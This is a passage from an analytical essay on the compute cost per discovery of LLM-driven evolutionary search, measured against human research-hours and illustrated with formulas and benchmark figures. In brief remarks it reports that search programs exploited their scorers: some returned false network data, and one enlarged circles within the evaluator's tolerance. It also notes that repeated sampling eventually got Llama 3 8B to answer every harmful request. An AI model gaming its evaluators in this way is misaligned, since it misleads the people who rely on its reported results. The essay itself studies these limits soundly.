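If every error pushed K in the same direction, it could be as low as $6 or as high as $4,500 per hour. It is unlikely that all three errors line up like this. For independent errors in quantities that multiply or divide, the squares of the logarithms add, which gives a combined width of

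√((ln 50)² + (ln 9.1)² + (ln 1.75)²) = 4.5.

Thirty-five runs at about $1,060 each cost about $37,000. The middle value of H on a logarithmic scale is 283 hours, so the central estimate is about $130 per research-hour. The range is about $14 to $1,300, a factor of roughly 90 (e^4.5). An hourly rate of $100 lies well inside this range, so these figures can't show whether FunSearch was cheaper than a mathematician for this discovery.

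H accounts for about 75% of the sum under the square root, the success rate for 24%, and the cost of a run for less than 2%. The share for cost is too small, because the $800 to $1,400 range was for a different kind of FunSearch run. If the true cost could be anywhere from half the lower figure to double the upper one ($400 to $2,800), H would still account for about 64%.

More runs would therefore do little to narrow the range for K. Halving the width of the success rate's range on a log scale would take about four times as many runs. The additional 420 runs would cost $336,000 to $588,000, at $800 to $1,400 each, and the top of the range for K would still be about 60 times the bottom. Halving the log-scale width of the range for H instead, from a factor of 50 to a factor of 7, would reduce that ratio to about 20. Specialists might be able to do this in a few days, for a few thousand dollars,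 if they could agree on a narrower estimate.

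## How the model and the search settings change the cost

The range for the cap set assumed that the cost of a run was uncertain by a factor of about two. The user's choices can change the cost far more. *X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a later search method that found cap sets of 512 vectors in three of five searches, each limited to 20,000 model calls. It estimates that 20,000 calls cost about $18, which comes to $30 per success. FunSearch's figures gave $28,000 to $49,000 for a cap set of the same size. For any fixed H, K would differ by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

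Part of that gap comes from cheaper models, part from the method, and part from knowing in advance that 512 was possible.

### Cheap and strong models

Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on an autocorrelation inequality with two models. The strong model cost roughly 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token, but the cheap one needed about twice as many calls. If both used the same number of tokens per call, the search would cost between 1/15 and 2/15 as much with the cheap model, a saving of 87% to 93%. The saving is nearer 87% if most of the cost is for input. Beating the published bound cost a few dollars with the cheap model. If it cost $3, the strong model would have cost $23 to $45.

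The cheap model used twice as many tokens, so K doubles in tokens per research-hour but falls by about 90% in dollars per research-hour.

The cheap model costs less per discovery until it needs 15 to 30 times as many calls as the expensive one. Georgiev and colleagues found that this ratio tends to be larger on harder problems, and on Nikodym sets the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

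Twice as many calls also means twice as many evaluations. Let m be the cost of one call to the strong model and e the cost of one evaluation. For each strong call, the cheap model needs two calls and two evaluations, so it is cheaper overall only if

2 × (m / k + e) < m + e, or e < (1 − 2 / k) × m,

where k is the price ratio, between 15 and 30. The evaluation has to cost less than 87% to 93% of a strong call. At 10 cents per call, as with GPT-5.4 in an earlier section, the limit is about 9 cents, which pays for two or three minutes on a GPU at $2 to $3 an hour. The autocorrelation problem is quick to evaluate, so it suited the cheap model.

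Larger models hardly seem to help on some problems. Zhai and colleagues counted the calls that different models needed for a problem about error-free communication. Thirteen signals are arranged in a circle, and a receiver may confuse neighbouring ones. The task is to find the largest set of five-signal codewords in which no two can be confused. The best known set has 9,633 codewords.

| Model | Calls needed in three runs | Average |
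|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (17 billion parameters active per token) | 1,287; 2,141; 1,037 | 1,488 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 736; 1,211; 4,199 | 2,049 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 1,132; 503; 2,507 | 1,381 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,077; 456; 3,680 | 2,071 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 147; 1,061; 1,181 | 796 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | not reached in 10,000 calls | – |

The smallest model needed the fewest calls on average. With equal tokens per call, Qwen2.5 72B would have needed about 26 times as much arithmetic as the 7B coding model. But three runs are too few to rank the models, since Qwen2.5 72B varied from 736 to 4,199 calls. Only one model failed, and Zhai and colleagues think this was because it often ignored instructions about how to format its answers. All these searches started from a function that FunSearch had found for a smaller circle, and the count excludes the inference used to find it.

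Results were also mixed in a test with fixed spending. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* introduces a search method called CostAda and reports results on eight tasks, with a budget of $1 per run for GLM-5 and $5 per run for GPT-5.4. GLM-5, with a fifth of the budget, had the better average on four of the eight tasks.

### Combining two models

Georgiev and colleagues noticed that searches with only strong models sometimes did worse than searches that occasionally used a cheaper one. They suggest that a weaker model adds variety even though its ideas are worse on average. Zhai and colleagues chose at random between Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5 72B and found no significant benefit. The random mix averaged 2,424 calls, slightly worse than either model alone.

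Another approach is to give the models different jobs. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *FrugalEvo*, have a strong model propose strategies and a cheap one write and refine the code. They also put the unchanging parts of each prompt first, so that the provider can charge the lower cached price for them. In one configuration the strong model is GPT-5.6 Terra and the cheap one is GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs a tenth as much per token. On a signal-filtering task with $2 per run, the average scores were:

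| Who plans and who codes | Average score |
|---|---|
| Terra plans, Luna codes | 0.778 |
| Luna does both | 0.749 |
| Terra does both | 0.685 |

Chen and colleagues think the Terra-only run had too little money left for exploration after its expensive coding calls. The result also weakens their comparison with other methods, which had to use Terra for everything. The best of these, AdaEvolve, scored 0.720, above FrugalEvo's 0.685 with Terra alone. FrugalEvo's lead on this task therefore depended on a cheaper model that the other methods could not use. A fairer test of the method would have given AdaEvolve the same $2 to spend on Luna.

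### Parallel threads

AlphaEvolve can run several threads at once, each making its own calls to the model. Georgiev and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10 and 20 threads on the autocorrelation problem. The search beat the published bound much sooner with 20 threads than with 2, but it used more calls in total.

Doubling the threads roughly doubles the number of calls per hour, so the total would stay the same only if the time to discovery fell by half. It fell by less, so going from 2 threads to 20 must have made the search less than ten times faster. For example, if each thread makes 30 calls an hour and the search takes 10 hours with 2 threads and 2 hours with 20 (invented figures), the total rises from 600 calls to 1,200. One likely reason for the extra calls is that a thread can't build on an improvement that another thread hasn't finished yet.

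The results were noisy and cover only one simple problem, but they mean that a search run quickly can have a higher K than the same search run overnight. Measuring only elapsed time would make the faster search look more efficient.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

The same number of proposals can go into a few long runs or many short ones. Oved and colleagues used their logs of 40 runs to estimate the result of every possible split, without making new model calls. For a given depth, they take the best score from each run and order the 40 scores from lowest to highest, x₁ to x₄₀. In a random group of k runs, x_j is the best score with probability

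C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(40, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding up gives the expected best score for k runs. With about 800 proposals to spend, the best splits were as follows, written as runs × iterations:

| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling requests to a language model | 4 × 196 | 36 × 22 | 7 × 115 |
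| Sending data between cloud regions | 6 × 134 | 5 × 162 | 7 × 114 |
| Scheduling transactions | 4 × 198 | 13 × 60 | 19 × 40 |

On the first task, EvoX did best with four long runs and OpenEvolve with 36 short ones. The bottom row is less reliable because two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the scorer exploit described earlier. Many short runs probably looked good in that row because they were more likely to include one of those two runs.

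With all 8,000 proposals available, the best depths for the nine combinations in this table ranged from 40 to 171 iterations, so none needed the full 200. However, in six of the nine, the best split used all 40 runs, so the best depth is the iteration by which the top program had appeared. Another 40 runs might produce their top program later. Oved and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet predict the best split without running the whole grid.

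The number of runs also changed which method scored higher. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve led after one run, with 0.0304 to EvoX's 0.0296. After 40 runs, EvoX led with 0.0352 to 0.0350. AdaEvolve's lead after one run may not hold when both methods use the same number of tokens, because its proposals used about 1.5 times as many as EvoX's.

EvoX's rise from last to first on the cloud task was larger but also more suspicious, because some programs returned false network data there. If the score is the reciprocal of the transfer cost, EvoX's best program would have a cost of about 549. None of the five methods that Chen and colleagues tried on a task from the same benchmark got below 618.

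For a fixed target, the best number of iterations per run is the one that uses the least inference per success. Suppose 10% of runs reach the target within 50 iterations and 20% within 200. Short runs then need an average of 500 iterations per success, and long runs need 1,000. The difference in tokens would be even larger, because prompts grow during a run.

Restarting weak searches has a similar effect. Zhai and colleagues ran four searches side by side and restarted the two with the lowest scores after every 3,200 calls. This produced the three successes in five on the cap set, whereas none of five attempts without restarts reached 512. The difference may be luck, since all three successes would fall in the restart group one time in 12 even if restarts had no effect.

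### Methods that promise fewer calls

X-evolve needs fewer model calls because each call can produce many programs. The model writes a program and marks parts of it as adjustable, listing options for each. Three parts with three options each give 27 programs, and one program from the study had 3³¹ versions, over 600 trillion. An ordinary search procedure then tests batches of versions, choosing options more often if they appeared in high-scoring versions. When the score stops rising, it removes the weaker options and stores the program for use in later prompts.

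Zhai and colleagues claim to use roughly two orders of magnitude fewer model calls than FunSearch, about 10,000 compared with 2.5 million. They call the comparison rough because FunSearch is not fully open and its main model is no longer available. The gap is smaller if the 2.5 million are answers rather than prompts, because FunSearch took four answers to each prompt.

The gap also shrinks when measured in tokens. An X-evolve call takes about 2,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, so a search of 20,000 calls uses 60 million. The estimate for a FunSearch run was 900 million, 15 times as many. The gap widens again when measured per success, because X-evolve succeeds more often on the cap set problem. It uses 100 million tokens per success, compared with about 32 billion for FunSearch.

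Neither comparison includes running the evaluator. On the communication problem, X-evolve reached a score above 9,126 in fewer than 11 model calls, compared with more than 2,854 without adjustable parts. But it did not greatly reduce the number of evaluations. The best average result came after about 1.37 million evaluations with batches of 64 programs, and after about 260,000 with batches of eight. At 14 seconds per evaluation, the average in the FunSearch run, these would take about 5,300 and 1,000 processor-hours. Zhai and colleagues warn that evaluation may become the bottleneck.

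The instructions in the prompt also affected the search. For the cap set, Zhai and colleagues added a sentence that steered the model toward symmetry and relations between neighbouring entries. The same sentence helped on admissible sets but slowed the search on the communication problem. A user with a new problem would not know which hint to give, so the cap set price is what it costs to repeat a known result with a tuned method. With three successes in five attempts, that price is uncertain, ranging from about $19 to $120 per success. X-evolve also set a new record, raising the lower bound on cap set growth from 2.2202 to 2.2203.

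CostAda keeps one program per call but decides more carefully where to spend the money. Most search methods favour populations that have recently improved, whatever the improvement cost. CostAda divides the improvement by a factor that rises with the cost of the step:

credit = (λ × g + (1 − λ) × d) / (1 + λ′ × log(1 + c / c₀))

Here g is the improvement in the best score overall, d is the improvement within one population, c is the cost of the step, and c₀ is a fixed reference cost. The weight λ is the share of the budget already spent, and λ′ is the larger of λ and 0.25. CostAda therefore rewards progress within a population early on, then shifts to rewarding mainly new overall records and penalising expensive steps more heavily.

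If two populations improve equally fast per step but a step in one costs six times as much, a method that ignores cost, picks one at random and stays with it gets, on average, (1 + 1/6) / 2 = 58% of the improvements it would get by spending the same money on the cheaper one. In one example run, the cost of a step varied four- to sixfold. The same $1 paid for 53 iterations with AdaEvolve, 60 with CostAda and 80 with EvoX, so a comparison at equal iterations would have favoured AdaEvolve, whose iterations cost the most.

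With the same model, token prices and evaluator, CostAda matched its strongest competitor's final quality for at most half the cost in 13 of 16 combinations of task and model. Each average is taken over three runs, and the budget includes retries and guidance calls but not the evaluator. Reaching the same average score on half the budget does not necessarily halve the cost of a discovery, because that cost depends on how often a run reaches a set target.

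ShinkaEvolve, Sakana AI's system, saves samples by adapting how it chooses parent programs and rejecting candidates that are too similar to earlier ones. When Chen and colleagues gave every method the same dollar budget, ShinkaEvolve beat OpenEvolve's average in only 3 of 10 combinations of mathematical task and model. These were three-run averages from a competing team, so they are weak evidence against ShinkaEvolve, but they show that sample counts are not a reliable measure of cost.

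FrugalEvo's best-known result is on packing 26 circles of any size into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. It reached a sum of 2.635990 for $0.55 with one pair of models and 2.635996 for $1.68 with another. Chen and colleagues report that two multi-agent systems, CORAL and SwarmResearch, spent about $50 on average for nearly the same sums. That is 30 to 90 times as much, although FrugalEvo's prices are for the best of three runs. The new record is only 0.000013 above the 2.635983 that OpenEvolve and EvoX both reached. It is doubtful because FrugalEvo's program enlarged the circles slightly within the evaluator's tolerance, which could account for the whole margin.

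The four studies limited the searches in different ways:

| Study | Limit on a search | Basis of the comparison | Not in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oved and colleagues | 200 iterations per run | same model and evaluator | differences in tokens per proposal |
| Zhai and colleagues | 10,000 to 50,000 model calls | FunSearch's published figures | evaluations |
| *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* | $1 or $5 | same model, prices and evaluator | evaluator time |
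| Chen and colleagues | $0.50 to $2 | same budget, but only FrugalEvo has the cheap model | evaluator time |

### Reasoning per candidate

A user can also spend more on each candidate by letting the model reason longer or run its own tests before it submits a program. Suppose this multiplies the model cost per candidate by r. It pays off if the chance of success per candidate rises by more than

(r × m + e) / (m + e).

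Long reasoning is easiest to justify where testing is expensive. If a model call costs 10 cents, five times as much reasoning raises that to 50 cents. When evaluation is almost free, each candidate then has to be five times as likely to succeed to keep the cost per discovery the same. When each evaluation takes a GPU-hour at $2.50, the cost per candidate rises only from $2.60 to $3.00, so each candidate has to be only about 15% more likely to succeed.

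*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) uses a model to write reward functions, the rules that score a robot's behaviour during training. Testing one candidate means training a controller, which can take hours, so the paper measures search effort by the number of candidates. In logs of a conventional search, 77% of 684 candidates neither improved the best score nor appeared in a later prompt. The paper's system lets an agent read the full history, including failures, before it writes the next batch. With the same number of candidates, it raised the success rate on ten manipulation tasks by 29.9% over the average of the other methods. The agent presumably used more tokens per candidate, so this gain would not carry over to a problem where testing a candidate takes one second.

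The code around the model, often called the harness, builds the prompts, runs the tools and decides what to keep. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) examines its design. In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), swapping the coding-agent program, one part of the harness, changed average scores by less than 0.8%, while switching the model to Claude Opus 5 raised the score on signal filtering by 10%. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) states its main claim in its title, and the changing rankings in Oved and colleagues' tests are consistent with it.

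### What a cost report has to state

Anyone who publishes a cost per discovery, or a K based on one, should add these settings to the record of tokens and prices described earlier:

- the share of calls that went to each model, and the reasoning setting
- the number of parallel threads and the total number of calls, not only the time to discovery
- the number of runs, the depth of each, the rules for stopping and restarting, and how many runs reached the target
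- the starting program and any hints in the prompt, with a note of any that came from an earlier search
- the number of evaluations, the time limit for each, and the tolerance that the evaluator allows
- the other models, hints and settings that the team tried first, and what those trials cost.

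## What more sampling buys in theory

A user can always draw more samples without changing the model or any setting. Whether this raises the conversion factor K depends on the task. If the target is fixed, the inference needed per success stays the same however many samples the user allows. If the score can keep rising, or the task is a list of problems of mixed difficulty, each further result takes more inference than the last. K then rises too, unless people would also need more hours for the later results.

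The arithmetic is simplest for independent sampling, so that comes first.

### A fixed target

The formulas for repeated runs also apply to samples. If each sample has a chance p of reaching the target, the chance of at least one success in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

and the first success takes 1 / p samples on average. If p is one in a million, 1 million samples succeed 63% of the time, 2 million 86%, and 5 million 99.3%. The second million seems like a worse deal than the first, since it adds only 23 percentage points. But a user who stops at the first success pays for it only in the 37% of cases where the first million failed, and in those cases it has the same 63% chance.

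If a search stops at its first success or after n samples, it uses (1 − (1 − p)^n) / p samples on average. Dividing by its chance of success, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives 1 / p samples per success for any n. In the example, a search with a limit of 2 million uses about 865,000 samples on average and succeeds 86.5% of the time, which is 1 million samples per success. The human hours H don't depend on the limit either, so K stays the same and the marginal conversion factor equals the average.

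A user who launches all 2 million samples at once loses this advantage. The search then uses 2 million / 0.865 = 2.3 million samples per discovery, because successes after the first only repeat it.

In practice p has to be estimated. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 independent samples per problem on mathematics and coding tasks. If N samples contain c successes, they estimate the chance that k samples contain at least one as

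1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k).

With one success in 10,000 samples, this gives a 50% chance of at least one success in k = 5,000 samples. Putting p = 1/10,000 into the simpler formula gives 39%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. If there are no successes, the data are consistent with any p below about 3 / N, including zero.

### An improving score

Many searches have no fixed target, and the user simply wants the best score. Suppose the share of samples that score above x is e^(−θx), an exponential tail. The expected best of n samples is then

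(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / θ ≈ (ln n + 0.577) / θ.

Going from a thousand samples to a million raises this from 7.5 to 14.4 units of 1 / θ, so a thousand times the inference doesn't quite double the score. At an invented price of 1 cent per sample, the costs are:

| Samples | Expected best score | Total cost | Average cost per unit | Cost per unit since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 | $10 | $1.34 | – |
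| 10,000 | 9.8 | $100 | $10 | $39 |
| 100,000 | 12.1 | $1,000 | $83 | $390 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | $10,000 | $695 | $3,900 |

Each tenfold increase in samples adds 2.3 units. By a million samples, the most recent units have each taken more than five times as many samples as the average unit, so the average over the whole search is a poor estimate of how many samples the next improvement will take.

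The gain from more samples depends on the tail of the score distribution. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) works out how the best of n draws grows for a range of distributions. With a Pareto tail, where the share above x falls as x^(−β), the best grows as n^(1/β). If β is 3, a thousandfold increase in samples multiplies the best score by 10. With a normal distribution, the best grows only as the square root of ln n, so going from a thousand to a million samples multiplies it by about 1.4.

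The tail determines how large a new record is, but not the chance of setting one. After n draws, the next one beats the best so far with a probability of about 1 / n, because each draw is equally likely to be the highest. For the same reason, the user needs another n draws for an even chance of another record.

Many of the mathematical problems in earlier sections also have a maximum score. The symmetric admissible set can't have more than 3,003 vectors, so more samples can't improve the score after a search has found the full set. If scores are spread evenly below a maximum, halving the gap between the best score so far and the maximum takes about twice as many samples.

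The shape of the tail also depends on how the evaluator expresses the score. If x has an exponential tail, e^x has a Pareto tail, so the same programs would seem to improve slowly when scored by x and rapidly when scored by e^x. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a later improvement is worth the extra inference, but we can tell from the hours people would need to make it.

### Research as draws from a tail

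Economists have modelled human research in the same way. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models researchers as drawing new production techniques from probability distributions and keeping the best. In the model, breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances, which would explain why US research employment rose sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. If patents are a fair measure of discoveries, each discovery came to require about six times as many researchers.

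Steady percentage growth in Kortum's model requires a Pareto tail and an exponentially growing number of draws. In Jones's restatement, productivity then grows at the growth rate of the draws divided by β, the exponent of the Pareto tail. If draws increase by 4% a year and β is 2, productivity rises by 2% a year. With an exponential tail, the same 4% growth in draws would add only a fixed amount to productivity each year, so percentage growth would fall towards zero.

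Jones shows that growth can continue with thinner tails if ideas are combinations of earlier ones. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes, or about a million for twenty ingredients. The best of 2^N draws from an exponential tail grows in proportion to N, so exponential growth in N is enough to sustain exponential growth in the best idea. Jones also finds some support in the data, since patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have all risen substantially, whereas Kortum's version predicts a constant flow of valuable new ideas. However, publication counts are an imperfect measure of ideas, and evidence about a whole economy is of little use for estimating the tail of one evaluator's scores.

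An evolutionary search also recombines earlier finds, but it has to spend compute testing each combination. In Jones's model, adding a twenty-first ingredient creates a million new recipes, which researchers evaluate together. X-evolve comes closest to this because one of its programs had over 600 trillion versions, but the evaluator could test only a tiny fraction of them.

These models are useful for K because high-scoring results are rare for people too. A record that has survived many attempts takes more inference to beat, and probably more human hours as well.

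### Problems of mixed difficulty

On a list of problems, each new solution can take more samples than the last, even though the average number needed for any given problem stays constant. Suppose three problems have success chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 per sample, so they take 10, 1,000 and 100,000 samples on average. The easiest is usually solved first, so each solution takes about 100 times as many samples as the one before.

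Brown and colleagues measured this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues that a model has to fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each, 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. An attempt cost 0.72 cents at 2024 prices, which gives:

| Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost | Average per solved issue | Per additional solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
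| 1 | 48 | $2.16 | 4.5 cents | – |
| 5 | 89 | $10.80 | 12 cents | 21 cents |
| 250 | 168 | $540 | $3.21 | $6.69 |

Each of the last 79 issues cost about 150 times as much as each of the first 48. If attempts on an issue stop once it is solved, the cost per additional issue falls to at most $4.71, still about 100 times as much.

Over many problems, the results often follow a power law,

−ln(share solved) ≈ a × n^(−b),

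where n is the number of samples per problem and a and b depend on the model and the task. This is puzzling at first, because on any single problem the chance of failure falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential fall problem by problem and traced the power law to the mix. After 1,000 samples, the unsolved problems are mostly those with a success chance below about 1 in 1,000, so progress depends on how many problems have chances just below that.

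Suppose the density of problems near p = 0 is D × p^(b − 1). A problem with chance p is still unsolved after n samples with probability (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). Averaging over all problems gives an unsolved share of

∫ D × p^(b − 1) × e^(−pn) dp = D × Γ(b) × n^(−b),

where Γ(b) is a constant. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the results implies this density near zero. If a list has no nearly impossible problems, success rises faster than any power law. They found this with attempts to get Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests, since every request eventually succeeded.

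Their fits for the Pythia family of models on 128 mathematics problems give b = 0.194 for the smallest model and 0.370 for the largest. Once few problems remain unsolved, halving their share takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples, which is 36 times for the smallest model and 6.5 times for the largest.

On the fitted curve for the largest model, the next solution takes more samples than the average solution so far, and the gap widens as the sampling limit rises. If sampling on each problem stops at the first success or after 100 samples, the model solves 47% of the problems at an average of about 140 samples per solution, and the next solution takes about 400. With a limit of 10,000, it solves 87% at an average of about 2,200, and the next takes about 29,000, or 13 times the average.

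To a first approximation, a better model shifts the whole curve. Brown and colleagues found that models in the same family have curves of similar shape, so a given gain in the share solved takes roughly the same multiple of samples for each. If the shapes were identical, switching models would multiply the inference per solution by the same factor everywhere on the curve. The Pythia fits suggest that they are only similar, because b differs between models as well as a, and a pure shift would change only a. The larger models gain more on hard problems than on easy ones, which agrees with what Georgiev and colleagues saw with AlphaEvolve.

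Users can estimate such a curve from a smaller test. A pilot with 100 samples per problem can't distinguish a success chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, since both will usually produce no successes. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore count the problems with no successes and fit a distribution of success chances whose tail contains the same share of problems. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's relative error in estimating the exponent was about a tenth of that from fitting the success curve directly.

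The method assumes that the tail continues smoothly towards zero, but some problems may have no chance of being solved. Every Pythia model failed every problem in CodeContests, a set of programming competition tasks, even with 10,000 samples per problem.

### When human hours rise too

Rising inference doesn't by itself raise K, because harder results usually take people longer. What matters is which of the two grows faster. Suppose each step up in difficulty takes ten times as much inference, starting from 10 million tokens and 10 research-hours. K, in tokens per research-hour, then depends on how fast the hours grow:

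| Step | Inference | K if hours triple | K if hours grow tenfold | K if hours grow twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1 | 100 million | 3.3 million | 1 million | 500,000 |
| 2 | 1 billion | 11 million | 1 million | 250,000 |
| 3 | 10 billion | 37 million | 1 million | 125,000 |

If each step multiplies inference by g and human hours by r, it multiplies K by g / r. In the first case, step 3 takes 9 billion more tokens than step 2 and would take people 180 more hours. That is 50 million tokens per additional hour, above the average of 37 million.

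The same reasoning works for scores. If the search's scores have an exponential tail with rate θ and people's scores have one with rate φ, reaching score x takes inference proportional to e^(θx) and hours proportional to e^(φx), so K is proportional to e^((θ − φ)x). K rises with x only if high scores become rare faster for the search than for people. This comparison doesn't depend on the units of the score, because stretching the scale changes both rates by the same factor.

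On SWE-bench Lite, K would stay constant only if each of the last 79 issues took people about 150 times as long as each of the first 48, or about 100 times with early stopping. If an engineer needed 15 minutes for each issue in the first group, each issue in the last group would have to take 25 to 37 hours. This seems unlikely because every issue in the set needs changes to only one file, so K probably rose. A model may fail for reasons that hardly slow people down, such as misreading an instruction or not finding the right file.

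Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, gives a rough model of long agent tasks in which K rises very steeply with task length. It assumes that an agent's chance of finishing halves with each additional half-life of task length, while human cost rises only in proportion to the length. With an invented half-life of four hours, the cost per success relative to human cost is 4 times as high for an eight-hour task as for a very short one, and 1,024 times as high for a 40-hour task. A tenfold price cut would extend the affordable length by only 13 hours. The model describes an agent that loses everything when it makes a mistake, but an evolutionary search keeps its best programs, so a bad proposal wastes only its own cost.

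Measurements are scarce and disputed. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, publishes a widely used trend in the length of tasks they can complete. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Ord objects that this trend leaves out the cost of the work, and he sees moderate evidence that the cost per hour of human work is rising exponentially. An analysis published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached the opposite conclusion, finding that among the tasks models completed, longer ones did not have a higher ratio of AI cost to human cost.

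That is evidence for a constant K over the range the tasks cover. But counting only completed tasks leaves out failures, which made up 98% of the spending in the FrontierMath Erdős attempts. The tasks were also agent tasks rather than open-ended searches for a better score, so the finding may not apply to a record that many attempts have failed to beat.

K in dollars also changes with time. Epoch AI points out, in a reply to another of Ord's arguments, that the dollar cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly. If that cost halved every year, a step that takes ten times as much inference would cost as much in 3.3 years as the previous step costs today. For a result that isn't urgent, waiting may be cheaper than sampling more now.

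### The ceiling set by the evaluator

All these calculations assume that the evaluator recognises a success correctly. If it sometimes accepts wrong answers, more sampling produces more of those too. Let q be the chance that a sample is correct and accepted, and f the chance that it is wrong and accepted. The first accepted sample is correct with probability

q / (q + f),

which doesn't contain n. With q at one in a million and f at four in a million, four out of five apparent discoveries are false, whether the user pays for a thousand samples or a billion.

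Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then checked them with much larger test suites. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suites. Several of these models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited sampling.

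When tasks vary in difficulty, false results become more likely as sampling continues. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama gets them right 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it gets them right 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and reject 75% of wrong ones. Rejections are much more common on hard tasks, so the chance that a task is hard rises from 42% to 83% after one rejection and to 97% after two.

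In this model, a program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. The figure falls to 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third, and eventually approaches 37%. A single attempt gives an accepted program that is correct for 56% of tasks and wrong for 11%, while unlimited sampling raises these shares to 72% and 28%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the user should stop after two attempts, even if sampling is free. In the experiments, when a false result did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four language models shown. The false positive rate rose much more slowly for some language models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

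For a discovery, an exact second check removes the ceiling but takes time. Each real discovery requires checking 1 + f / q accepted results, which is five in the example above and 41 if a harder target cuts q to a tenth and leaves f unchanged. If each check takes a specialist one hour, the human work h per discovery rises from 5 to 41 hours, which can matter more than the additional inference. An evaluator that checks everything exactly, as for cap sets or finished Lean proofs, has f = 0. Scorer exploits are a harder case because an evolutionary search builds on them, so f grows during the run.

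Ranking answers by an unreliable judgement has a similar limit. Brown and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate answers to mathematics problems that had no automatic checker. At least one answer was correct for 82.9% of problems with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000. When they tried to pick the correct answer by majority vote or with a model trained to grade answers, the best method's success rate rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

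Measurement noise can also look like progress. If a thousand programs are equally fast and each timing has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1%, the fastest measured time will be about 3.2% too low on average. With a million programs, it will be about 4.9% too low. Timing the winner again removes the false gain.

### Feedback between samples

Brown and colleagues kept their attempts completely separate. An evolutionary search does the opposite, so p changes from one sample to the next. The chance of success after n samples becomes

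1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n),

where p_i is the chance for sample i given the earlier failures.

Feedback can raise these chances greatly. Suppose a target needs two changes to a program, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a sample. If the chances are independent, one sample in a million contains both. A search that detects the first change and builds on it needs about 1,000 samples for each, or 2,000 in all, which is 500 times fewer. In Oved and colleagues' logs, a proposal used roughly six times as many tokens as an independent sample, so the search would use about 80 times fewer tokens.

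The example favours evolution. It requires the evaluator to reward the first change on its own, and a strong model may write both changes together because they are related. The search can also settle on a change that improves the score but leads to no further progress, which makes later samples less likely to succeed than independent ones. The next section covers tests at equal cost that measure which effect is larger.

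The success formula still applies to separate runs, since one run doesn't affect another. FunSearch's 140 cap-set runs therefore count as 140 trials with four successes, not as hundreds of millions of trials.

In a longer run, later samples can build on earlier ones. Lengthening runs lowers the inference used per success only if the success rate rises by a larger factor than the inference per run.

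## Testing evolutionary search against plain sampling at equal cost

Unlike plain sampling, evolutionary search shows the model earlier programs and uses selection to choose them. To measure the effect of each, researchers remove one or both and compare the results at the same budget. Some teams have matched the number of programs and others have matched dollars or tokens, and this choice affects the result.

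### FunSearch without feedback

Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared FunSearch with a version without evolution on the symmetric admissible set I(15,10), whose full size is 3,003 vectors. The version without evolution put only the user's initial program in every prompt and kept the best answer. Each version had five runs of about 2.5 million programs. FunSearch found the full set in two runs, while the version without evolution never found it. The largest sets FunSearch found were also bigger on average. Of the components tested, removing evolution or the hand-written skeleton reduced performance the most.

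The success counts alone don't show that evolution is more efficient than plain sampling. The five runs without evolution produced 12.5 million independent samples and no success, which is compatible with a success chance of up to about 1 in 4 million per sample. FunSearch had two successes in the same number of programs, or one in about 6 million, so plain sampling could have needed as few programs per success. The main evidence for evolution is the sizes of the sets, which show the search getting closer to the target.

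Comparing the methods at an equal number of programs rather than an equal number of tokens probably made little difference here. The earlier estimate of 450 tokens per program includes about 150 for the program's share of the prompt and 300 for the answer. Plain sampling would still have to generate the answers, so with equal tokens it could have tried at most 1.5 times as many programs of the same length.

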